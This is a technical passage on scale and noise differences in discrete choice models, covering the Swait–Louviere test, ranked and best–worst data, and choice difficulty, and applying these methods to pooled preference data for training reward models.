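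An estimated scale ratio needs checking. If the sources differed only in scale, the ratio of market to survey coefficients would be the same for every attribute. In the separate fits, the market coefficient is 86% of the survey one for cost, 13% for time on public transport and 201% for time spent getting to and from the stop. Imposing the rescaled survey coefficients on the market data lowers the log-likelihood from −266.3 to −320.1. The estimated ratio of 0.475 is therefore a compromise between very different ratios, and it may partly reflect differences in taste. It also hides differences in error variance between modes within each source. When Hensher and Louviere gave every mode in each source its own error variance, the estimated elasticity of solo driving with respect to fuel cost in the survey was −0.47, compared with −0.80 in their standard joint model.

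### The Swait–Louviere test

Marketing researchers had a related problem comparing groups of customers. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* explains that a larger price coefficient in one market segment may mean that its members care more about price, or only that they choose more decisively. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test to distinguish these possibilities in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). For two sources with K attributes in common and no source-specific terms, the test runs as follows.

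1. Fit each source separately, with its own K coefficients, and add the two log-likelihoods to get L_separate.
2. Fit both sources jointly with one set of K coefficients. Fix the scale of one source at 1 and estimate the relative scale λ of the other. Call the log-likelihood L_free.
3. Test for shared tastes. The separate fits use 2K parameters and the joint fit K + 1, so compare 2(L_separate − L_free) with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If it exceeds the critical value, tastes differ, and the procedure stops.
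4. If shared tastes survive, fit the sources jointly again with λ = 1 to get L_equal. Test for equal scale by comparing 2(L_free − L_equal) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The order of the tests matters because λ has a clear meaning only if tastes are shared. An analyst who tests for equal scale first may find a highly significant λ that merely averages over differences in taste, as the Australian ratio may do.

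The analyst must know which source each record came from, and the shared attributes must mean the same thing in both. Bradley and Daly require at least two shared coefficients. With only one, some λ would reconcile almost any two estimates of the same sign, and the shared-taste test would have zero degrees of freedom. One source must serve as the reference, because choices identify only the ratio of the scales. If the sources disagree about a few attributes, the analyst can give those attributes separate coefficients and estimate λ from the rest. However, choosing the exceptions after seeing the data makes the test less trustworthy.

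### Random answers that pass for shared tastes

Failing to reject the hypothesis that people share the same tastes is weak evidence that they do. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, demonstrate this with a survey of 318 people about projects to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. Respondents chose among three packages that differed in location, the species of bird protected and the share of "direct" compensation. For the demonstration, the researchers treated 68 people who seemed to have answered at random as a separate sample from the other 250.

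They also simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. Group A gives the attributes weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Group B ignores the first two attributes, gives the others weights of 1 and −1, and makes noisier choices.

| | Wildlife survey (K = 5) | Simulated groups (K = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, separate fits | −1,734.47 | −10,929.05 |
| Log-likelihood, shared coefficients and free scale | −1,738.65 | −10,929.05 |
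| Log-likelihood, shared coefficients and equal scale | −1,838.98 | −10,941.14 |
| Shared-taste statistic | 8.34 on 4 degrees of freedom | 0.02 on 3 degrees of freedom |
| 5% critical value | 9.49 | 7.81 |
| Equal-scale statistic (critical value 3.84) | 200.7 | 24.2 |

In the wildlife survey, the test does not reject shared tastes (p = 0.08) and overwhelmingly rejects equal scale. An analyst who followed the procedure mechanically would report that the 68 people want the same things as the 250 but choose less consistently, even though four of the five coefficients have opposite signs for the two groups when each is fitted separately. A positive scale cannot reverse a sign, so the joint fit shrinks λ for the 68 to about 0.00000002 and gives their three options almost equal probability in every choice.

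The joint model combines the 250 people's own model with random guessing for the other 68, so the shared-taste statistic, 8.34, equals the statistic for whether the 68 people's separate model beats random choice. The test therefore amounts to checking whether these 68 people answered at random, and it could not rule that out. If they did, their answers contain no information about their tastes.

The difference between the simulated groups is harder to detect because group B is not choosing at random. The estimated λ of 0.32 implies a coefficient of about 0.04 for B on the first attribute. B's own estimate is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.06, judging from the reported fit statistics. The data are therefore consistent with both indifference to the attribute and a noisy version of A's taste for it. By the usual large-sample approximation, each group would need roughly 100,000 people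 for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time.

Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the scale of every group and restate the coefficients in each group's own units. In the simulation, all four coefficients are significant when A is the reference group, but the first two are not when B is. This indicates that the evidence about B is thin, but it cannot show that B is indifferent. In another simulation, two classes of people have the same tastes by construction, yet the coefficients are significant only for the more consistent class because the relative scale is estimated too imprecisely. A coefficient can therefore lose significance after rescaling either because the group is indifferent or because there is too little data. Checking each source against random choice and reporting a confidence interval for λ would expose cases like that of the 68 respondents.

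### Running the test on reward-model data

A developer who pools preference datasets usually knows which dataset each label came from, and so could run an equivalent test. No published work appears to apply the Swait–Louviere test to pooled reward-model datasets.

The simplest version uses a linear reward. The developer takes, say, 50 features of each response from a fixed language model, fits the weights on each dataset separately, and then fits one set of weights to both with a free λ. The shared-taste statistic has 49 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of about 66. The features link the datasets, so the datasets don't need to contain the same pairs, but each feature has to vary in both. If one dataset has coding questions and the other has requests for emotional support, a feature such as length may be desirable in one and not in the other. The test should then reject shared tastes,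 given enough data.

When training a full neural network, the developer can multiply the score difference by λ in the loss for each record from the second dataset, and learn λ together with the network. This adds one parameter per dataset and would correct the two-source error in which a pooled fit ranked A above C, provided the datasets overlap enough to identify λ. The chi-squared distribution is no longer reliable, because developers stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum and the effective number of parameters is unclear. Comparing log-likelihoods on held-out records is more practical. The developer should again resample whole annotators to estimate the uncertainty.

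Large datasets have the opposite problem from the simulated groups. With hundreds of thousands of labels, the test will reject the hypothesis of shared tastes over differences too small to matter, so the size of the improvement in held-out loss is more informative than the p-value. An estimate of λ close to zero still warrants suspicion, as in the wildlife survey, because the second dataset may contain either random labels or consistent labels from people who disagree with the first group.

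### What published noise rates measure

Published noise rates may not replace the test. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may have corrupted labels, and 20–30% in HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It suggests estimating a dataset's rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of it.

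Like any share of correct choices, such a rate depends on both the scale and the size of the gaps between responses. A dataset that pairs two answers from the same model therefore tends to look noisier than one that pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, even if the same people label both.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour* illustrates the problem with colour experiments in which one observer repeatedly tried to click on the redder of two boxes on a screen. The reported error rate was 9% over 6,100 trials in which the differences were spread evenly from zero to 60 units of red. It rose to 50% over 7,000 trials that used colours from a range the observer tended to confuse. The observer and the computer were the same in both sets of trials, and the main change was in the pairs of colours shown.

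A noise rate also does not identify the kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues test their method by reversing 20% or 40% of the training labels at random. If the original annotators choose the better response 99% of the time, reversing 20% of the labels lowers this share to 79.4%, whereas halving the scale lowers it only to 90.9%. If the original share is 90%, the two changes give almost the same result, 74% and 75%. With 20% of labels reversed, the share cannot exceed 80% however much better one response is, whereas with a lower scale it can still approach 100%. Accuracy under reversed labels is therefore poor evidence of how a method would perform when scales differ.

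Their method trains two reward models side by side, each on the records that have the lowest loss under the other. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels reversed, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 64.4% to 74.4%. This selection helps with wrong labels but can distort honest disagreement. If annotators split 75–25 on a pair and the filter discards the minority's labels, the remaining labels are unanimous and the fitted reward gap becomes too large.

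### Weighting a source instead of rescaling it

Machine-learning researchers more often respond to unequal sources by changing how much each record counts. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) multiply each record's Bradley–Terry loss by a nonnegative weight w. They train a reward model, measure its loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, and calculate how a slight change in each weight would have altered that loss. They then adjust the weights and repeat.

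The training data included 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. When the trusted set consisted of science, mathematics and coding questions, weighting reduced the loss on separate test questions from 0.6631 to 0.5572. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little about these questions. In another experiment, the researchers combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's language models. Without weights, the mixture did no better than the human data alone, but with weights it gave the best results. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

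These gains are substantial, but they do not show that the sources differed in scale, because the weights can also improve the result by favouring relevant topics or discarding bad labels. A weight also does not correct a difference in scale. If one group alone judges a pair and chooses the better response 95.3% of the time, the weighted loss is lowest at a gap of 3 whether w is 0.1 or 10. Giving that group a relative scale of 3 moves the minimum to a gap of 1.

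In the earlier example, where careful and hurried groups judged different pairs, freely fitted scores therefore wrongly rank A above C under any positive weights, while the right relative scale corrects the order. If both groups judge the same pair, changing the weights only moves the fitted gap between the values each group's labels would give separately. For a true gap of 1 in the hurried group's units, weighting the careful labels three times as heavily moves the fitted gap from 1.67 to 2.17, while rescaling gives 1. The difference between weighting and rescaling is less clear in real training, because a network whose training stops early fits low-weight records less closely.

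Weighting is the better remedy when a source's labels are systematically wrong or reflect tastes that the developer does not want to copy. A weight near zero removes the influence of such labels, whereas no positive scale can turn them into evidence for the intended reward. Driss and colleagues found that their weights usually repaired the damage from adding comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Weighting requires a trusted target set, which had 3,000 comparisons in that experiment and 6,796 in the one on science, mathematics and coding. A relative scale can be estimated without a trusted set if the sources share the same tastes.

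Driss and colleagues' data would suit the Swait–Louviere test because Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs of responses that Arena's users compared. One human label per pair is too little to estimate that pair's log-odds, but a reward based on shared features could combine evidence across pairs. The test could then indicate whether Gemini's labels reflect the same preferences as the users' labels with more or less noise, or different preferences.

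## Rankings and best–worst answers split into pairs

The noise can also change within a single answer. An annotator may rank five responses, or mark only the best and the worst, instead of choosing between two. Developers ask for rankings because one reading of the responses then yields many comparisons. The two usual ways of turning a ranking into likelihood terms make different assumptions about noise.

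### Four choices or ten pairs

Suppose an annotator ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. One way to read this is as a series of choices. The annotator picks A from all five, B from the remaining four, C from the remaining three, and D over E, which makes four choices. Marketing researchers named this model the exploded logit, according to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, while economists called it the rank-ordered logit. The manual for Stata notes that it is also the Plackett–Luce model. If r₍ₘ₎ is the score of the response in position m and there are K responses, the probability of the ranking is

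P(ranking) = ∏ₘ exp(s·r₍ₘ₎) / Σ_{l ≥ m} exp(s·r₍ₗ₎), for m = 1, …, K − 1.

This formula is exact if the annotator forms one impression of each response, with independent Gumbel errors, and sorts the responses by those impressions. The probabilities multiply because, with Gumbel errors, learning that A came first does not change the odds among the other four.

The other way is to list every pair. Five responses give ten pairs (A over B, A over C and so on), and the developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to all of them. As Fang and colleagues note, the Plackett–Luce model implies the Bradley–Terry formula for any two of the ranked items, so with enough rankings, fitting the pairs recovers the right scores. But the ten pair probabilities do not multiply to the probability of the ranking. With three equally good responses, for example, each of the six possible rankings has probability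 1/6, but the product of three even-odds comparisons is 1/8. Over the six rankings, these products add up to only 3/4. The remaining quarter belongs to the two cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

Treating the pairs as independent therefore overstates the evidence. When the K responses are equally good, the true variance of the fitted scores is (K + 1)/3 times what the formula for independent pairs gives. For five responses the factor is 2, so the ten pairs provide as much information as five independent ones. The exploded logit gets slightly more from the same ranking, equivalent to 5.4 independent pairs.

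### Scales that fall with rank

People may put more care into choosing their favourite than into ordering the options they dislike. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, allowed for this by giving each rank its own scale:

P(ranking) = ∏ₘ exp(sₘ·r₍ₘ₎) / Σ_{l ≥ m} exp(sₘ·r₍ₗ₎), with s₁ = 1.

Ranking five responses adds three free scales, s₂, s₃ and s₄. To estimate them, the analyst needs the whole ranking and must assume that the same scores apply at every stage. The options that remain at each stage must also differ in value. The formula describes a respondent who ranks from the top down. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, point out that when the scales differ, no distribution of errors drawn once for each option produces this formula, so the respondent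 has to form new impressions at every stage.

Hausman and Ruud found that the unexplained variance grew towards the bottom of the ranking. Bradley and Daly (1994) give the most detailed published figures in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. They analysed interviews with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. Each commuter completed three experiments, on service levels, bus stops and vehicles. In each experiment, the interviewer placed cards describing the best and worst possible bus service at opposite ends of a metre stick, and the commuter arranged nine more cards between them. Bradley and Daly split each ranking of nine into eight choices and estimated the scale of each choice relative to the first.

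| Choice | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The decline is uneven but large. If commuters would order two cards correctly 90% of the time at the scale of the first choice, they would do so only 63% of the time at a scale of 0.24. Adding the seven scales raised the log-likelihood by 69 to 117 units. An increase of about 7 is enough for significance in a likelihood-ratio test with seven extra parameters.

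Fitting a separate scale for each rank also changed the relative importance of the attributes. With a single scale, commuters seemed to value avoiding a change of bus about as much as a 20% shorter journey (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.53). With separate scales, avoiding the change was worth 2.3 times as much as the shorter journey. A pooled fit can distort such ratios because commuters' preferences determine which cards are left for the noisy choices at the end.

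A second survey in the same paper lacked that link. Dutch travellers made a series of pairwise choices between train services, on average 13 each. Their scale fell as they tired, and from the fifteenth choice onwards it was about a quarter of its level at the second. But a computer had shuffled the order of the pairs, so no kind of service was concentrated among the later answers. The estimated value of travel time barely changed, from 11.60 guilders an hour with one scale to 11.56 with a separate scale for each position. Fitting separate coefficients at every position did not significantly improve the fit, so a change of scale alone describes these data well.

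One scale per rank is not enough to describe the rankings. When Bradley and Daly fitted separate coefficients for each rank, the log-likelihood rose by a further 108 to 180 units, a significant gain even after allowing for 30 to 42 more parameters. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and F. Shiroishi had also found coefficients that differed between ranks in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data* (1992). Some of the constants attached to particular options grew down the ranking while the other coefficients shrank, whereas a falling scale would shrink them all. In terms of the Swait–Louviere test, the hypothesis of shared tastes fails, and the scales in the table partly average over differences between the coefficients. Lower ranks look noisier in all three studies, but the studies differ on whether one scale per rank is enough to describe the change.

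Bradley and Daly advise using only the first three or four ranks, checking how the results change as further ranks are added, and estimating the scales in any case. For a reward model, discarding the lower ranks has a drawback that it doesn't have in a transport survey. It removes most of the evidence on how bad the bad responses are, and the policy needs that evidence to avoid them.

### Errors of another shape

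Yan and Yoo offer a different explanation for the same pattern, which is that the errors may not follow a Gumbel distribution. They simulated people who each form one impression of every option and rank the options by it, drawing the errors from the Gumbel and from other distributions with the same variance. They then fitted the model with a scale for each rank. With five options and normal errors, the estimated scales for the second, third and fourth choices averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63. With errors from a two-peaked distribution, they averaged 0.67, 0.53 and 0.49. With Gumbel errors, they stayed at about 1. In samples of 500 people with normal errors, the usual test for consistent ranking rejected consistency 95% of the time, although every simulated person ranked consistently.

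This is possible because the Gumbel distribution has a longer right tail, so an option often looks much better than it is but rarely much worse. For three options whose values are 1 apart, the exploded logit with s = 1 puts the best option first 66.5% of the time and the worst last 70.2% of the time. With symmetric errors, the two percentages would be equal. Someone whose errors are symmetric therefore makes more mistakes at the bottom than the Gumbel model predicts, which lowers the fitted scale.

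Bradley and Daly had checked their method on simulated rankings and recovered scales close to 1. But they drew the simulated errors from a Gumbel distribution, so the check rules out a fault in the procedure but not Yan and Yoo's explanation. A different error distribution could also account for some of the results on coefficients. In Yan and Yoo's worked example with uniform errors, adding the second rank makes one constant slightly larger and another much smaller, depending on which option is the baseline. This resembles the pattern Ben-Akiva and his co-authors observed.

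Normal errors could produce a good part of the Stockholm decline, but probably not all of it. In a rough calculation with normal errors and nine options that differ only slightly in value, the fitted scales fall to 0.76 at the second choice, 0.49 at the fifth and 0.33 at the eighth. The Stockholm scales at the eighth choice were lower, between 0.19 and 0.24. The Stockholm cards also differed considerably, and Yan and Yoo found that the effect weakens as the options become more distinct. A less regular error distribution might produce more of the decline.

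Which explanation is right affects whether to split a ranking of five items into four successive choices or ten pairs. If people sort by a single impression of each item, the probability that A ranks above B depends only on the gap between them and the distribution of the difference between two errors. That difference is symmetric whatever the shape of the original errors, and for normal errors it gives almost the same curve as Bradley–Terry. Splitting the ranking into pairs is then fairly safe from this fault, but the exploded logit, which uses the successive choices, is exposed to it. If people are instead more careless about the lower ranks, both methods give wrong results unless the model includes the change in scale.

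### Best and worst choices

Asking only for the best and the worst of a set avoids the tedious middle of the ranking. With five responses, these two answers settle seven of the ten pairs, since the best beats the other four and the worst also loses to the three in between. Researchers call the method best–worst scaling. Davis and colleagues write its likelihood as two steps. The respondent picks the best option b from the whole set, then the worst option w from the rest:

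P(b, w) = exp(s_B·r_b) / Σⱼ exp(s_B·rⱼ) × exp(−s_W·r_w) / Σ_{j ≠ b} exp(−s_W·rⱼ).

The minus signs make the second step a choice of the lowest value. Setting s_B to 1 makes s_W the scale of worst choices relative to best choices. To estimate s_W, the analyst must know which answers were best choices and which were worst choices, and must assume that the same scores underlie both.

Davis and colleagues applied this to a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile. Each of seven questions showed four of seven possible reasons not to monitor the coastal areas that the organisations manage, and respondents chose the most and least important. The test for shared tastes gave a statistic of 6.39 on 5 degrees of freedom (p = 0.27), so a single set of scores was acceptable. The test for equal scales gave a statistic of 16.4 on one degree of freedom, which rejected the hypothesis. The estimated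 scale of the worst choices was 0.37.

The shape of the errors cannot easily explain so low a figure. If respondents form one impression of each reason, with any symmetric errors, and their preferences are weak, this model gives a relative scale of 0.75 for sets of four. Gumbel errors give 1.25. But the evidence for shared tastes is weak. In the separate fits, only the seventh reason stands out in the worst choices, and respondents clearly thought it unimportant. The fifth reason was the most popular in the best choices, but its coefficient in the worst choices has the opposite sign and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The worst choices may show little beyond one strong dislike, just as the 68 wildlife respondents' answers may have shown no preferences.

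A further analysis of the same data by Davis and colleagues supports this reading. Their model sorted respondents into a more consistent and a less consistent group, with three quarters in the less consistent one. In that group, no coefficient for worst choices differed significantly from zero. The relative scale of worst choices fell to 0.065 in this model, but the figure is uncertain because the software could not determine the coefficient of the seventh reason. Worst choices in this small sample were still less informative than best ones, though the size of the difference depends on the model.

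### Ranked responses in reward-model training

OpenAI had to choose how to convert rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to speed up the work. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. When the team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate record, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data.

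The paper attributes this to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same task. A footnote explains that when every pair is a separate record, each response in a ranking of K takes part in up to K − 1 updates of the network (eight when K is nine). The model tended to overfit after one pass, so repeating responses within a pass also led to overfitting.

The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

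loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The network now scores each response once and adjusts to all of its comparisons in a single update. This took much less computation, and the paper reports much better accuracy and loss on held-out data.

Averaging also gives every prompt the same total weight. The calculation for equally good responses puts a ranking of four at 3.6 independent pairs and a ranking of nine at 10.8, three times as many. Averaging therefore underweights long rankings somewhat, while a plain sum over pairs would overweight them, counting the ranking of nine six times as heavily as the ranking of four. The underweighting is a minor drawback if averaging prevents overfitting.

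Pairs split from one ranking are dependent even when scale does not vary. Suppose an annotator is equally careful at every rank but happens to overrate response A. That mistake affects every pair that contains A. If the responses are equally good, the outcomes of A against B and A against C have a correlation of 1/3. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, A is certain to beat C. Unlike the dependence caused by an annotator's unknown scale, this dependence remains even when the analyst knows the scale, because the pairs share the same momentary impressions.

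Keeping one random pair from each ranking would remove the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, but not any difference in scale. In one example, A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than C. Annotators choose the best of the three with a scale of 1, then order the remaining two with a scale of 0.5. Over many rankings, A finishes above B 72.1% of the time and B finishes above C 65.9% of the time. The log-odds are 0.95 and 0.66 although the gaps in value are equal, so a Bradley–Terry fit makes the gap between B and C too small relative to the gap between A and B. Collecting more pairs in this way would not restore the equal spacing.

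Batching the pairs by prompt still applies one scale to all of them, and clustering the standard errors by ranking or by annotator does not change the estimates. An exploded logit with a separate scale for each rank accounts for both the dependence between pairs and the differences in scale, provided that annotators rank from the top down with fresh Gumbel errors at each stage. Yan and Yoo's simulations give reason to check this assumption before trusting the fitted scales, for example by asking some annotators to compare random pairs of the same responses without ranking them. If they judge pairs of poor responses about as consistently as pairs of good ones that are equally far apart in quality, the apparent noise in the lower ranks comes from the ranking task or the shape of the errors, rather than from some option sets being harder to judge.

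The question doesn't arise for most current reward-model data, because annotators see only two responses at a time. When a prompt has several comparisons, the usual remedy is still InstructGPT's, which Lambert's textbook (current to September 2026) describes as putting all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging them. Lambert also lists a "K-wise" loss, which scores the whole set together, among the variants of the standard reward model. Neither method includes a scale for each rank. To add one, a developer would need a record of which pairs came from the same ranking, which a file of shuffled pairs doesn't contain.

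## Option sets that are harder to judge

Showing annotators only two responses avoids the carelessness that can set in towards the end of a ranking. But some pairs may still be harder to judge than others because the responses are long or technical, or because each is better in a different way. If so, s varies between pairs even when one person judges them all. Choice researchers have looked for this effect since the 1990s, but they mainly struggled to distinguish choices that are hard to judge from choices between options of nearly equal value.

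### Hard pairs and close pairs

Suppose travellers value ten minutes saved and $2 saved at 1 unit each. Route A is ten minutes quicker than route B and costs the same, so it is worth 1 unit more. Route C is thirty minutes quicker than route D but costs $4 more, so it is also worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit more. With a constant scale of 1, 73.1% of travellers should choose A over B, and the same share should choose C over D. If 90% choose A and 65% choose C, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.62. Travellers have then responded about 3.5 times as strongly to the same gap in value in the easier comparison, which is evidence of a difference in scale.

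Suppose a third pair of routes differs in value by only 0.2. If the scale is still 1, we should expect 55% of travellers to choose the better route. A 55–45 split is therefore consistent with a constant scale, even though travellers disagree more about this pair than about any other. Disagreement alone is not evidence that the scale has changed. To show a change, the analyst needs evidence that choices respond more or less strongly to value gaps of the same size, and must estimate those gaps from other choices.

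Close pairs also provide little information about the scale. If two options are equally good, people choose each half the time whatever the value of s. When s is near 1 and the gap is known, one choice across a gap of 2 carries about 42 times as much statistical information about s as one choice across a gap of 0.2. Even a large dataset may therefore not show whether its pairs were hard to judge if most of them are near-ties.

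### A scale that depends on the task

The usual model for this kind of variation is the heteroscedastic logit. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs but makes the scale a function of observed features of the task:

P(A over B) = σ(s(r_A − r_B)), with s = exp(γ′z).

z is a list of task features, and γ holds one coefficient for each. The exponential keeps s positive. There is no constant term because its effect could not be separated from the overall size of the rewards. If every coefficient in γ is zero, then s = 1 and the model reduces to the standard one, so a likelihood-ratio test with one degree of freedom per feature can compare the two. The documentation for *mlogit*, a package that estimates choice models, uses the inverse form, dividing utility by a standard deviation that depends on the features (Croissant, 2020).

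For example, let z contain response length in hundreds of words (coefficient −0.1) and an indicator for specialist questions (coefficient −0.5). For a general question with 200-word responses, s = exp(−0.2) = 0.82. For a specialist question with 600-word responses, s = exp(−1.1) = 0.33. If the gap is 2 in both cases, annotators pick the better response 83.7% of the time for the general question and 66.1% of the time for the specialist question.

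The model requires the features to be recorded for every choice and tastes to stay the same across tasks. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose strongly criticise attempts to estimate a scale that varies randomly between people. They exempt models that tie the scale to measured features, but warn that such a scale can still absorb differences in taste that the analyst has left out of the model.

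Trade-offs are especially prone to this problem. Suppose the weight given to a dollar has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people. A price difference of $1 then adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the gap between two options, and a difference of $10 adds 2. The ordinary error in a comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.8 when s = 1. Under a model with one price coefficient for everybody, choices would look much noisier at the larger price difference, even if each person chose equally consistently at both.

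Finally, the features have to vary separately from the gap. If every specialist question had a small gap and every general question a large one, a coefficient for specialist questions would depend almost entirely on the shape of the logistic curve. The analyst needs some specialist pairs with large gaps and some general pairs with small ones.

### Trade-offs, dominant options and the size of the task

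Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere (1999), in *The Effect of Attribute Variation on Consumer Choice Consistency*, asked what happens to consistency when options differ more on individual attributes but the average difference in their utility stays the same, as with routes C and D. They varied prices in a choice experiment and measured consistency by the variance of the error. Consistency fell as the price differences grew and as the general level of prices rose. The second effect is harder to explain by trade-offs, since raising every price by the same amount doesn't change the differences.

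Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, separated two sources of difficulty. One is the size of the task, which they measured by the number of mental steps needed to find the best option. The other is the difficulty of the trade-offs, for which they used three measures:

- the spread of the values that an option's attributes contribute, which should make the choice harder;
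- the covariance of these values between options, which is high when two products are strong on the same attributes and should make the choice easier;
- the difference in total value between options, which should also make it easier.

Their choice sets had three, four, five or seven options described by three or seven attributes. All three trade-off measures affected accuracy, but the size of the task had no significant effect. They suggest that people notice a larger task and work harder at it, but do not adjust their effort enough when the trade-offs get harder. Their model also lets tastes vary between people, which makes it less likely that the trade-off effects come only from differences in taste.

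However, their result for the total difference in value is weak evidence about scale, because a wider gap improves accuracy even if the noise stays the same. One of their accuracy measures is the gain in correct choices over guessing, as a share of the largest possible gain. For a pair with s = 1, this measure rises from 0.46 to 0.76 when the gap widens from 1 to 2.

The easiest choices have an option that is at least as good as the others on every attribute. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, call such an option dominant and show that one can easily enter a survey by accident. With three options, three attributes and three levels per attribute, 89.3% of all possible choice sets contain a dominant option. Analysts usually delete these questions, although some include one on purpose to check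 whether respondents are paying attention. The first question in the pairwise survey that Bradley and Daly analysed for fatigue had a dominant option, and its estimated scale was much larger than that of any later question.

Bliemer and colleagues keep the dominant options in the data and let the scale depend on a measure of regret, meaning what a person gives up on individual attributes by choosing one option over another. If a person can choose an option without giving up anything, the minimum regret is zero and the model can assign a high scale. They tested the approach on eight versions of a route-choice survey, using simulated and real choices. Dominant options mainly affected the scale and could bias the estimates. The regret-based scale corrected for them without discarding any questions.

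Evidence on the size of the task is more mixed. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, systematically varied five features of a route-choice survey in Chile: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels and the number of questions per person. They fitted a heteroscedastic logit and found that all five affected the error variance. Respondents became more consistent over roughly the first nine questions and less consistent after that. A British study with a similar design, *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates*, found that complexity may matter less than expected and does not necessarily give poorer results. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, studied the same question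 in environmental economics.

An extra option can make a choice easier as well as harder. In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues compared surveys that offered one, two or three alternatives to the status quo. They found evidence that more alternatives made the choice more complex, but also made respondents more likely to find one that suited them. Their estimates of how much people valued the outcomes did not differ between the surveys.

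Caussade and colleagues likewise found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. This is reassuring for transport planners, because willingness to pay is a ratio of two coefficients and a common scale cancels out. Developers who train a policy under a KL penalty are less protected from scale differences, as the example of dosage and restaurant answers showed.

### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

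Counting options and attributes requires a separate coefficient for each feature. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, a staff paper issued without peer review, replaced them with one number. They calculated the probability Q of each option from an ordinary logit with a scale of 1, and defined the difficulty of the set as its entropy,

H = −Σ Qⱼ log Qⱼ.

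Entropy, H, is zero when one option is certain to win. It is greatest when all options are equally attractive, at 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. The scale was s = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²). The squared term allows the effect of entropy on the scale to change direction, as an earlier theory of effort had suggested. People may try harder as a choice becomes more difficult, until it becomes too difficult and they fall back on rules of thumb.

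Swait and Adamowicz expected the noise to be greatest at intermediate levels of difficulty. They fitted the model to ten existing datasets, four of real choices and six from surveys. The test statistic in the table compares the model with one that has a constant scale, and values above 5.99 are significant.

| Dataset | Options per choice | Choices | Test statistic | Error variance as entropy rises |
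|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt purchases (real) | 3 | 1,641 | 136.6 | Falls |
| Canoeing sites (real) | 5 | 1,723 | 4.2 | No significant change |
| São Paulo commuting (real) | 7 | 2,826 | 34.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Courier services (real) | 9 | 1,670 | 82.6 | Rises, then falls |
| Apartment rental (survey) | 3 | 567 | 14.5 | Rises, then falls |
| Moose-hunting sites (survey) | 3 | 832 | 18.8 | Falls |
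| Orange juice (survey) | 4 | 1,120 | 88.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Orange-juice bundles (survey) | 4 | 2,909 | 0.5 | No significant change |
| Camp sites, Atlantic (survey) | 6 | 8,463 | 24.2 | Falls |
| Camp sites, West (survey) | 6 | 13,955 | 10.3 | Falls |

Tests reject a constant scale in eight of the ten datasets, but the noise does not keep growing with difficulty in any of them. In the orange-juice survey, the estimates imply that the standard deviation of the errors peaks at an entropy of about 0.54. By an entropy of 1.25, where the four juices are almost equally attractive, it has fallen to less than a quarter of the peak. The effect is much smaller for the camp sites, where the scale is about 35% (Atlantic) and 21% (West) higher at the greatest possible entropy than at zero.

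Swait and Adamowicz offer two explanations for the fall in noise at high entropy. People may put more effort into difficult choices, or the errors may shrink because the options are so similar. The second explanation is incomplete, because similarity between options does not by itself imply smaller errors. They also acknowledge that some of the apparent variation in scale could come from differences in taste, which their model ignores.

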